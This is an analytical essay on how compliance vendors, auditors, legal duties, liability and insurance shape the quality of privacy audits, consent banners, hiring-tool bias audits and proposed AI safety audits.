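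*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the designs of 680 consent banners from the five leading vendors, collected in a September 2019 scan of the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. It checked each banner against three basic legal conditions: the visitor has to take a clear action to consent, rejecting everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box is ticked in advance.

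Only 11.8 percent of the banners met all three requirements. About a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the site as consent, half had no button for rejecting everything, and 56 percent had optional boxes already ticked. One vendor, Quantcast, supplied 73 of the 80 banners that passed. Seven of the 401 banners from the other four vendors passed.

These were minimum conditions, so the true rate of compliance was probably lower. The study can't show whether vendors or website owners were at fault, because owners can change a banner's settings. Four of the five vendors had at least one banner that passed, so their products could meet the conditions. But popular set-up menus let an owner count scrolling as consent, even after the owner had set the tool to check whether visitors were in the EU.

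### Why a website might want a worse banner

Nouwens and colleagues also measured how the designs affected people's choices. They recruited 40 people in the United States, where real consent banners would not interfere, and installed a browser extension that showed them eight designs during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. In 93 percent of cases, participants never went past the first page.

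The participants were mostly young and well educated, and many came from a university mailing list, so the exact figures may not hold for the public. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, though, and it matters to the people who buy banners. If a news site has a million visitors a month and earns one cent more from each visitor who accepts tracking, another 22 percentage points of consent would bring in $2,200 a month. For the site's owner, a banner that makes refusal easy is a worse product, unless the owner expects a fine or a complaint. Quantcast published a report that more than 90 percent of users had consented to data processing, a figure that would appeal more to website owners than to their visitors.

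### What improved the banners

Banners have improved since then. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed old versions of 11,364 websites in 30 European countries from web archives. Among the 2,479 sites where it found a banner throughout the period, the share that let visitors reject tracking rose from 2.9 percent in September 2018 to 30.7 percent in September 2024. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) reviewed studies published between 2019 and 2024 and also found a generally positive trend.

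The archives are incomplete, and a manual check of 500 sites found that the method detected only 53 percent of their banners. The trend is therefore more reliable than the exact level. The measure is also lenient in that it counts reject buttons that visitors have to click through to find.

Dimova and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to website owners responding to legal pressure. At the end of 2021 the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. By March 2022 about 16 percent more French sites offered a reject option, and another 22 percent did by September. The campaign group noyb had a similar effect. In May 2021 it targeted 500 websites that used OneTrust's banners, and by August 42 percent of them had fixed their problems.

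Compliance was also higher in countries where regulators had published guidance (a correlation of 0.62) and where they had brought more cases (0.42). These correlations could have other causes, such as a public that cares more about privacy. Slovakia reached 43 percent with no recorded cases or guidance of its own, perhaps because its websites responded to cases and guidance in other countries. The findings reflect well on CNIL, where one of the study's authors works.

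The vendors seem to have contributed less to the change. If they had led it, most of their customers' banners should have improved together when the law became clearer, but no major vendor ever had all of its banners comply. Sites that built their own banners also improved at about the same times as sites that bought one.

Dimova and colleagues may be slightly too hard on the vendors, however. In 2024, 55 percent of Cookiebot's banners and 49 percent of OneTrust's had a reject option, compared with 27 percent of banners that site owners had built themselves. A good product may make compliance easier, or owners who already meant to comply may be more likely to buy one. Only 13 percent of banners from the free tool Cookies Consent had a reject option, so using a consent tool did not guarantee that a site offered one.

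There is some evidence that tracking fell too, which better banners alone would not show. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study of 2,000 popular websites which found that consent tools reduced tracking, although 90 percent of the sites still used cookies that could identify individuals. Another study they cite found fewer outside trackers on private companies' websites in September 2018 than in February, with the largest fall in advertising. Under the older European cookie rules, by contrast, the share of websites breaking the law had stayed the same for four years. Data protection law therefore improved companies' conduct as well as their paperwork, but conduct improved much less than the number of banners would suggest.

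### How vendors turned the law into features

To comply with the GDPR, companies bought consent banners as well as software that keeps an inventory of personal data, answers customers' requests to see or erase their records, or produces the risk assessments the law requires for some uses of data. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, a trade body, profiled 51 vendors of privacy technology in 2017 and 192 a year later.

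The legal scholar Ari Waldman studied this trade for *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) by interviewing engineers, lawyers, privacy officers and vendors' executives, watching product demonstrations and attending industry conferences. Waldman applies Lauren Edelman's theory that organisations come to define the laws that govern them, and adds that with privacy much of this happens in software.

Vendors of privacy compliance software work from laws that mix definite duties, such as keeping records of how a company uses data, with vague ones, such as "privacy by design". Engineers can easily turn the definite duties into forms, reminders and databases, but they have to guess what the vague ones mean or leave them out. Customers see a screen of completed tasks, which reflects the parts of the law that were easy to turn into software. Waldman reports in ProMarket that almost 72 percent of vendors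 at some point presented their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general, although most products covered two or three of its many requirements at best. One company that promised easy compliance with "any data-related legislation" had 13 employees, none of them a lawyer.

The software can also change whose risk a company thinks about. The GDPR's risk assessments are supposed to identify dangers to the people whose data a company uses. Waldman found that training courses, guidebooks and some of the lawyers interviewed treated the assessments mainly as protection against fines and lawsuits. A completed template serves that purpose even if nobody changes the product. One former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

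Interviews like these show how a law can lose its substance when vendors turn it into a product, but not how often that happens. Waldman met many of the interviewees at conferences, and the study doesn't compare the conduct of companies that did and didn't buy the software. Waldman says many privacy officers work hard for consumers, and cites earlier interviews in which leading privacy officers described the law as a minimum. Some vendors also made modest claims. FairWarning, which sells to hospitals, said its program fully addressed five elements of an American health privacy audit and partly addressed 26 more. A buyer can check a claim like that and see what it still has to do itself.

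### The assessment that Facebook passed

The FTC also ordered some companies to hire outside examiners. A 2012 order required Facebook to have its privacy programme assessed every two years. Facebook chose the accountancy firm PwC, and the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, according to the Daily Herald.

PwC concluded in its report for the two years to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users through an app. Facebook had learned of the problem in December 2015, during the period PwC assessed. The public saw the report only after the scandal broke, when the privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request.

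PwC could reach its conclusion partly because of the kind of review it was conducting. The IAPP, the trade body that counted the vendors, explains that an audit measures a company against criteria set in advance, while an assessment like PwC's certifies that the company meets a standard it has set itself. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) uses the accountants' term "attestation" for a review that relies on the company's own assertions. If Facebook's stated control were, for example, a policy that forbade app developers to pass on users' data, an assessor could confirm that the policy existed and that developers had agreed to it without finding out whether any of them had broken it.

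Google's first assessment shows how little evidence such a report might contain. The FTC wanted to know whether Google had a process for identifying privacy risks. According to Waldman, the assessor concluded in the published version that Google did, in words close to the FTC's own, and cited Google's answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. The redacted passages may contain better evidence. The auditors that AI developers hire under the White House Accord will have to answer a similar question, whether controls work as the developer intended.

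PwC did sometimes report problems. Its first assessment of Facebook, in 2013, included a caveat about the makers of phones and other devices, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. Some of these companies could retrieve information about users' friends who thought they had blocked such sharing. The overall verdict was favourable, so a reader who read only the conclusion would have missed the caveat.

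PwC's conclusion changed after the scandal. In a report that it couldn't complete, the firm said it would have found that the controls were "not operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the FTC was investigating Facebook, and a second favourable report would have embarrassed PwC. The conclusion could also have changed because the controls had got worse or because PwC had tested them more thoroughly.

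In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. Under that order, the FTC approves the assessor, who has to "identify any gaps" in the privacy programme, according to *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, by Facebook's chief privacy officer (Protti, 2021). The reports go to the FTC, the Justice Department and a committee of Facebook's board. MLex reported that the new assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, found gaps and weaknesses. Facebook still paid a commercial firm for the work, but the firm now had instructions to look for failures, and the FTC had just shown that it would punish them. The unfavourable report therefore doesn't prove that either change alone would have been enough to produce it.

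### The three tests

None of these products reliably changed when the risk to users' privacy changed. A seal that TRUSTe failed to recheck stayed the same whatever the website did, and a consent banner can look identical whether a site shares data with five companies or 500. PwC's assessment might have changed if Facebook had stopped following its written procedures, but not necessarily if an app developer had started selling data.

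There is little evidence on whether examiners lose customers by being strict or reporting unfavourable findings. TRUSTe ran its lenient seal for years while BBBOnLine closed its stricter one, but BBBOnLine was also slow, and some applicants may have left for that reason. Protiviti replaced PwC after PwC's unfavourable report, but the new order also began then, which may explain the change.

Good results were a poor guide to later conduct in the two cases where anyone can check. TRUSTe's members behaved worse than other websites, and Facebook paid a record penalty two years after PwC passed its controls. Facebook is only one company, though, and incorrect assessments get more publicity than correct ones. Researchers could learn more by comparing the results of all FTC-ordered assessments with the companies' later violations.

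### Guardrails and governance software

AI governance software closely resembles the products Waldman studied, and a vendor can also advertise it as preparation for a whole law or standard when it covers only a few of the duties. Buyers could ask for a list like FairWarning's, which shows the requirements the product meets, those it partly meets and those it leaves to the customer.

Guardrails differ from consent banners because the buyer often suffers when a guardrail fails. A website can earn more from a banner that serves visitors badly, for example by hiding the reject button, but a company whose chatbot can read its email may lose its secrets if the guardrail misses an attack. Guardrail buyers therefore have a better reason to pay for quality, though that reason is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. If a chatbot helps a stranger commit fraud, the company that runs it may never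 find out, but it will hear from paying customers whose harmless requests the filter blocks. It may then prefer a filter that blocks less.

The privacy vendors' customers had to obey a binding law, the GDPR, but six years after it took effect, fewer than a third of the consent banners that Dimova and colleagues tracked had a reject option. An AI company that breaks a voluntary pledge faces no fine comparable to those under the GDPR, so products sold only to satisfy such pledges would probably achieve less.

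Compliance improved most clearly where regulators and campaigners demanded something specific that anyone could see. A volunteer can check for a reject button in seconds, so a small group like noyb could pursue 500 websites at once. Few AI safety promises are that easy to check. An outsider can test whether a published attack works on a chatbot, but can't tell whether the developer's red teaming was adequate. If a rule required only "adequate" testing, AI vendors could interpret it as freely as privacy vendors interpreted "privacy by design".

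## Whether legal duties, liability and insurance change what buyers want

New York City tried to make it easy for the public to check whether employers had audited their hiring software for bias. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to publish the results of an independent audit on their websites.

### New York City's bias audits

The law covers software that scores, ranks or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The auditor can't work for the employer, have helped develop the tool, or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor (Langenbucher 2026, *AI Gatekeepers*). The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

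The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. If the tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

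Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. The audit also leaves out age and disability. It doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers, so a tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1.

An audit that combines data from several employers can also hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, a ratio of 0.5. At nine other companies of the same size, it recommends 60 percent of both. The combined ratio is 0.95. Still, the ratio measures what the tool does, so it can fall when the tool starts rejecting more women, even if the paperwork stays the same.

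For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have ignored the law, or they may have had no such tool or one that the law doesn't cover. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override human decisions. Employers judge this for themselves, and outsiders can't see how they decide. The lack of a published audit therefore doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

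Employers with bad results have a further reason to stay silent, because a published ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the fines for a full year could in theory exceed half a million dollars. But employers have little to fear from them unless somebody detects the violations.

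The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but had received only two in about two years. Candidates can't easily complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using, and three-quarters of the calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline to complain about one went to the wrong place.

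### What newer laws ask auditors to establish

The laws and proposals of 2026 mostly concern frontier developers, and they differ in what an examiner has to find out.

| Measure | Status | Who must hire an examiner | What the examiner has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year | Whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and how its internal controls work |
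| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Nobody | In an audit the laws cover, whether a company has the controls that state law requires |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Nobody | Nothing, because a state office monitors compliance |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Large frontier developers, twice a year | Compliance, and whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate |
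| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Developers, with duties that vary by size | Whether the developer's framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds |
| Anthropic's proposed framework | Published June 2026 | Developers of advanced AI | Whether the developer's risk report is adequate, and how large the risks are |

Illinois was the first American state to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex (2026). Its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. According to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor's report must describe material deviations from the law, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts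 of interest. Illinois's attorney general can read the reports, and developers must publish summaries.

As with the controls in the White House Accord, the company sets much of the standard that the auditor applies. If a developer promises 200 hours of testing by biologists before each release but completes only 180, its auditor has to report a deviation. A developer that promises "appropriate expert input" could comply by holding a one-hour phone call with a biologist. Compulsory audits therefore give developers a reason to make their frameworks vaguer.

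Publication limits this somewhat, because customers and journalists can compare the two frameworks. The Great American AI Act would go further by having a licensed IVO also assess whether the framework, the monitoring and the safeguards are adequate, including whether an hour with a biologist was enough. The IVO would report to a federal centre, which could refer problems to the attorney general and revoke the IVO's licence.

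Adequacy is harder to judge than compliance, partly because there is little agreement about the key risks, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out. Two honest IVOs could therefore disagree about the same framework, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

Anthropic's position has moved towards binding rules. In 2024 it thought that the law would eventually require some third-party testing, but that nobody yet knew what standards to use. In June 2026 Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a qualified third party to run compulsory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Of the proposals in the table, this one most clearly ties a consequence to how dangerous the model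 itself is. It would also give developers the strongest reason to look for a lenient tester, so it would need strict rules on who can be a tester.

### California's two standards

SB 813, Fathom's bill to license IVOs, changed a great deal before it passed. The June 2026 version would have created a seven-member commission to write two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard would be used to assess whether a system met the requirements of state law, and an advanced safety standard to assess whether it substantially exceeded them, followed emerging best practice and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". Any registered auditor could apply the minimum standard, while the advanced standard was meant for IVOs.

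California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including contact details for crisis services. An auditor applying a minimum standard might check that the protocol exists and that the chatbot gives out the right phone number. An auditor applying an advanced standard might test whether the chatbot still responds well after three hours of conversation, or when the user only hints at suicide. A state label for systems that passed the harder test would have given operators a reason to pay for that test.

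Trade groups opposed the plan. TechNet argued that California's definition of "substantially exceeds compliance" would add to a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio and Connecticut were developing similar schemes. The California Chamber of Commerce said no seven people could know enough to write standards for medicine, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. These are reasonable objections to a small commission, but they apply less to the idea of a harder test.

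The legislature dropped both the commission and the two standards. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. The agency has to consider an applicant's technical staff, independence and ability to assess risks. No company has to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge market rates but can't make its fee depend on the result, and it has to report its methods and funding every year. These reports could help buyers compare IVOs, although an IVO may redact some of the information.

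AB 1405, which the governor signed the same day, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will open a public registry by January 2029, and after that only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove offenders. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. Legislators replaced this with a ban on seeking or accepting a job at the company during the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for one soon after signing a favourable report.

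The registry could matter more if California later made audits compulsory. By July 2026 the state had not required AI audits, and legislators had removed audit requirements from several bills, including the one that became the 2025 law on frontier developers. Industry groups had argued that AI auditing lacked common standards, professional rules and resources. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists several of these groups as opponents of the registry, which would supply some of the missing rules. Their positions are consistent if they doubt that a registry would be enough, but once it exists, it will be harder to argue that nobody supervises auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards more audits being required or expected.

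### How liability changes the choice of auditor

A legislature can also leave the choice of test to companies and make them pay for the harm they cause. Supporters expect whoever bears the loss to buy accurate tests. In the earlier example, a developer preferred a strict auditor only if a missed flaw would cost it more than $10 million. Suppose a missed flaw would cost the developer $4 million in lost customers and cost the people harmed $8 million. Without liability, the developer hires the lenient auditor, but if victims can recover all their losses from the developer, its cost rises to $12 million and it hires the strict one.

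Some recent laws make it easier for victims to recover damages. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and lets courts presume that a product was defective when proving the defect would be excessively difficult. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Metaverse Law. But in October 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, which leaves many other claims to national law.

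Whether liability leads companies to buy better tests depends on what they have to prove in court. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was, so it can avoid paying only by preventing the harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so evidence of care is valuable even if the flaw remains. Langenbucher notes that good documentation also helps a company rebut the presumptions in the EU directive. Liability can therefore increase demand for proof of compliance as well as for tests that find flaws.

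An early version of SB 813 would have made this problem worse. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), that version presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, although a victim could try to prove otherwise. Suppose a certificate from either auditor halved the damages the developer expected to pay, from $8 million to $4 million. A missed flaw would then cost the developer $8 million in total, and it would go back to the lenient auditor. The presumption would have improved testing only if the state had refused to approve lenient certifiers.

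The enacted law says only that an audit under its standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a judge can ask how thorough the audit was. If judges skip that question, as many did with employers' anti-discrimination policies, a weak audit could still protect a company almost as well as a thorough one.

Liability can also discourage a company from looking for safety problems. A cautious lawyer may recommend a narrower test or a spoken report, since victims could use an unfavourable report in court. Courts could counter this by also treating failure to run a standard test as negligence.

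### How insurance changes it again

Insurance can undo the effect of liability, because the company that chooses the auditor no longer pays the damages. If an insurer covers the full $8 million in damages for a fixed premium, a missed flaw costs the developer only the $4 million in lost customers. Repairs and delay would cost it $5 million if an auditor found the flaw, so the developer would save money if the auditor missed it.

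The insurer can restore the incentive by charging less to clients with strict auditors. In the example, three models in ten have a serious flaw, and the strict auditor misses 20 percent of the flaws while the lenient one misses 80 percent. The insurer expects to pay out $0.48 million per model with the strict auditor and $1.92 million with the lenient one, a difference of $1.44 million. Counting higher fees, more repairs and fewer lost customers, the strict auditor costs the developer $1.08 million more on average. A $1.2 million discount would leave both the developer and the insurer better off.

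This works only if the insurer can tell the two auditors apart. The insurer has more reason to try than a customer who just wants a certificate, because it loses money when it relies on a bad test.

Some insurers have begun to tie cover to testing. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla, which assesses AI models, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from underperforming AI. The *Financial Times* gave the example of a chatbot whose rate of correct answers falls from 95 percent to 85 percent. The insurers need the first measurement to be accurate, because an inflated score could make a chatbot seem to have got worse when it hadn't, and lead to claims. The policy is a poor guide to dangers present from the start, because it compares the tool with its own past performance.

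AIUC, which insures the AI agents it certifies, also has a stake in its tests being accurate. That stake grows with the share of each claim that AIUC, rather than the insurers it works with, has to pay. If it earned a commission on every policy but paid none of the claims, it would have much the same incentives as any other seller of certificates.

Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions.

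When an insurance policy excludes AI losses, the company that uses the AI bears them, which should make it more interested in accurate tests or in a specialised policy that requires them. But a small firm may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim, and until then it would carry the risk without changing how it buys or tests AI.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurance has existed since the late 1990s, and its supporters long expected it to improve security. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate or based the price mainly on a client's revenue, and some borrowed prices from competitors or other kinds of insurance. A client with excellent security might therefore pay about as much as a careless one of the same size. A study for the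 British think tank RUSI (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) concluded that cyber insurance had so far done little to improve security.

Large losses then changed insurers' behaviour. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, caused claims to surge from 2019. By the end of 2021, American prices had roughly doubled in a year, according to the broker Marsh. Many insurers began refusing cover to companies without backups or multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Companies that needed cover had to buy these protections, so insurers probably improved security at some of them.

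However, the insurers often relied on clients' answers to a questionnaire. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, told its insurer, Travelers, that it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company had used it to protect its firewall but not its servers. Travelers sued in 2022, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Travelers avoided paying, but a technical check before the policy began might have prevented the attack.

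Insurers can also learn which protections work by comparing those answers with later claims. The Marsh McLennan Cyber Risk Analytics Center did this in 2023 and found that automated hardening, which keeps computers in a secure configuration, had the strongest link to fewer incidents. Companies that used it were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident as those that didn't. This figure probably overstates the effect of hardening, because the companies that used it may also have been more careful in other ways. But it is still evidence about harm, which most certificates and benchmarks don't provide.

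Fear of lawsuits has made it harder for insurers to learn from security breaches. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, found that lawyers often direct the investigation after a breach so that its findings stay confidential in court. Some tell investigators not to write a report at all. The insurer that pays the claim may then never find out what went wrong, so it can't ask its other clients to fix the same weakness. AI insurers could avoid this by making a full technical report a condition of payment, though some clients would then buy from a less demanding insurer.

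### Losses that insurers can't price or pay

Insurers price most risks from past claims, but they have few for AI agents. Suppose an insurer covers 100 similar agents for a year without a claim. The 3/*n* rule for tests with no failures lets it rule out only a claim rate above about 3 percent a year. The fair premium for $10 million of cover could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $300,000. A discount for better testing may be smaller than the insurer's uncertainty about the price. The data also go out of date quickly because clients replace their models within months.

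Insurers also need their clients' losses to be mostly unrelated. Suppose 1,000 clients each have a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million in any year is below 1 in 500. But if all the clients use the same model and fail together, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but an insurer with $100 million in reserve could cover the independent claims and would be bankrupted by the $1 billion loss.

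Insurers have already faced losses at many companies from a single cyberattack. The NotPetya malware spread through Ukrainian accounting software in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers argued for years that an exclusion for acts of war applied. Lloyd's later told its insurers to exclude some attacks by states from standalone cyber policies. An executive at the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could handle a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

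The largest possible losses exceed what any developer could pay. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. A disaster that killed thousands of people would cause losses far above that limit. Outsiders would bear the rest, so insurance does not solve the main problem that public testing is meant to address.

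The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. Suppose a type of failure has a 10 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster that nobody could pay for. The disaster's expected cost is $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to the award for each smaller accident.

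Such awards would give developers a strong reason to find the flaw early. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, which even specialists can't do reliably. The award in the example is also 100 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A legislature would probably have to authorise larger awards.

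*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance and strict but limited liability for AI, drawing on American nuclear law. That law requires each nuclear operator to insure its reactors for about $500 million. If an accident at any operator's plant costs more, all operators must contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Shared liability gives each company a reason to care how well its competitors test. A pool of frontier AI developers might therefore want strict auditors for all its members, though the public would still bear losses above the limit.

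### Making auditors liable

Victims could also sue the auditor who approved a dangerous system. In finance, some scholars want auditors and rating agencies to be strictly liable to investors, usually up to a cap. As Langenbucher explains, the investors aren't part of the contract, so auditors and their clients can't agree to remove this liability. Under strict liability, courts also don't have to decide how careful the auditor should have been. An auditor who would lose more by missing a flaw than by losing a client would have a good reason to report flaws.

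Even in finance, strict liability for auditors has had little success. Germany responded to the fraud at the payments company Wirecard by making auditors more liable to the companies that hire them, but not to investors. The United States responded to the Enron scandal with a new supervisory board and rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors have limited powers to investigate, so strict liability could make them responsible for frauds that no reasonable audit would have caught. The claims could also be too large to insure.

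Strict liability could also drive away the safest clients. Suppose half of an auditor's clients are careful, with a 1 percent chance of a $10 million claim, and the other half are reckless, with a 9 percent chance. An auditor who can't tell them apart has to add $500,000 to every fee, although a careful client's expected claims are only $100,000. If audits are optional, as they mostly are for AI, careful clients may stop buying them. The auditor would then have only reckless clients and would have to add $900,000 to each fee.

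Langenbucher argues that these objections are stronger for AI. Financial auditors work with fairly settled concepts such as "materiality", whereas researchers and lawyers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean, so a court might hold an AI auditor liable for failing to meet a standard that nobody had defined at the time of the audit. Many AI auditors are also start-ups with little reputation to lose, so they may try to win clients by granting certificates easily. That makes some form of discipline more necessary, but a start-up with few assets can't pay large damages. Langenbucher would rely mainly on accreditation, independence rules and disclosure of testing methods.

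The scandal over PIP breast implants shows how unpredictable even ordinary liability can be. PIP, a French manufacturer, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system without checking the implants or discovering the fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, and left liability to national courts. Germany's highest civil court cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent. EU rules now require unannounced visits, which should do more to catch a similar fraud than the uncertain threat of a lawsuit.

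The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It requires the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems to carry liability insurance, but doesn't make clear whether the insurance has to cover the public or only the companies that hire the certifiers. Langenbucher thinks the narrower reading is more likely. A person harmed by a certified system could then sue the certifier only under national law, and the outcome could again differ by country.

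The case against strict liability is much weaker when an auditor lies about the work. A court doesn't need a settled definition of fairness to find that an auditor reported 500 tests and ran 50, or approved a model it never examined. Legislators could let victims sue for such false statements and leave difficult judgements about risk to professional supervision. Auditors like those in Gujarat who invented pollution readings would then be liable, but an auditor who searched honestly and missed an unfamiliar flaw would not.
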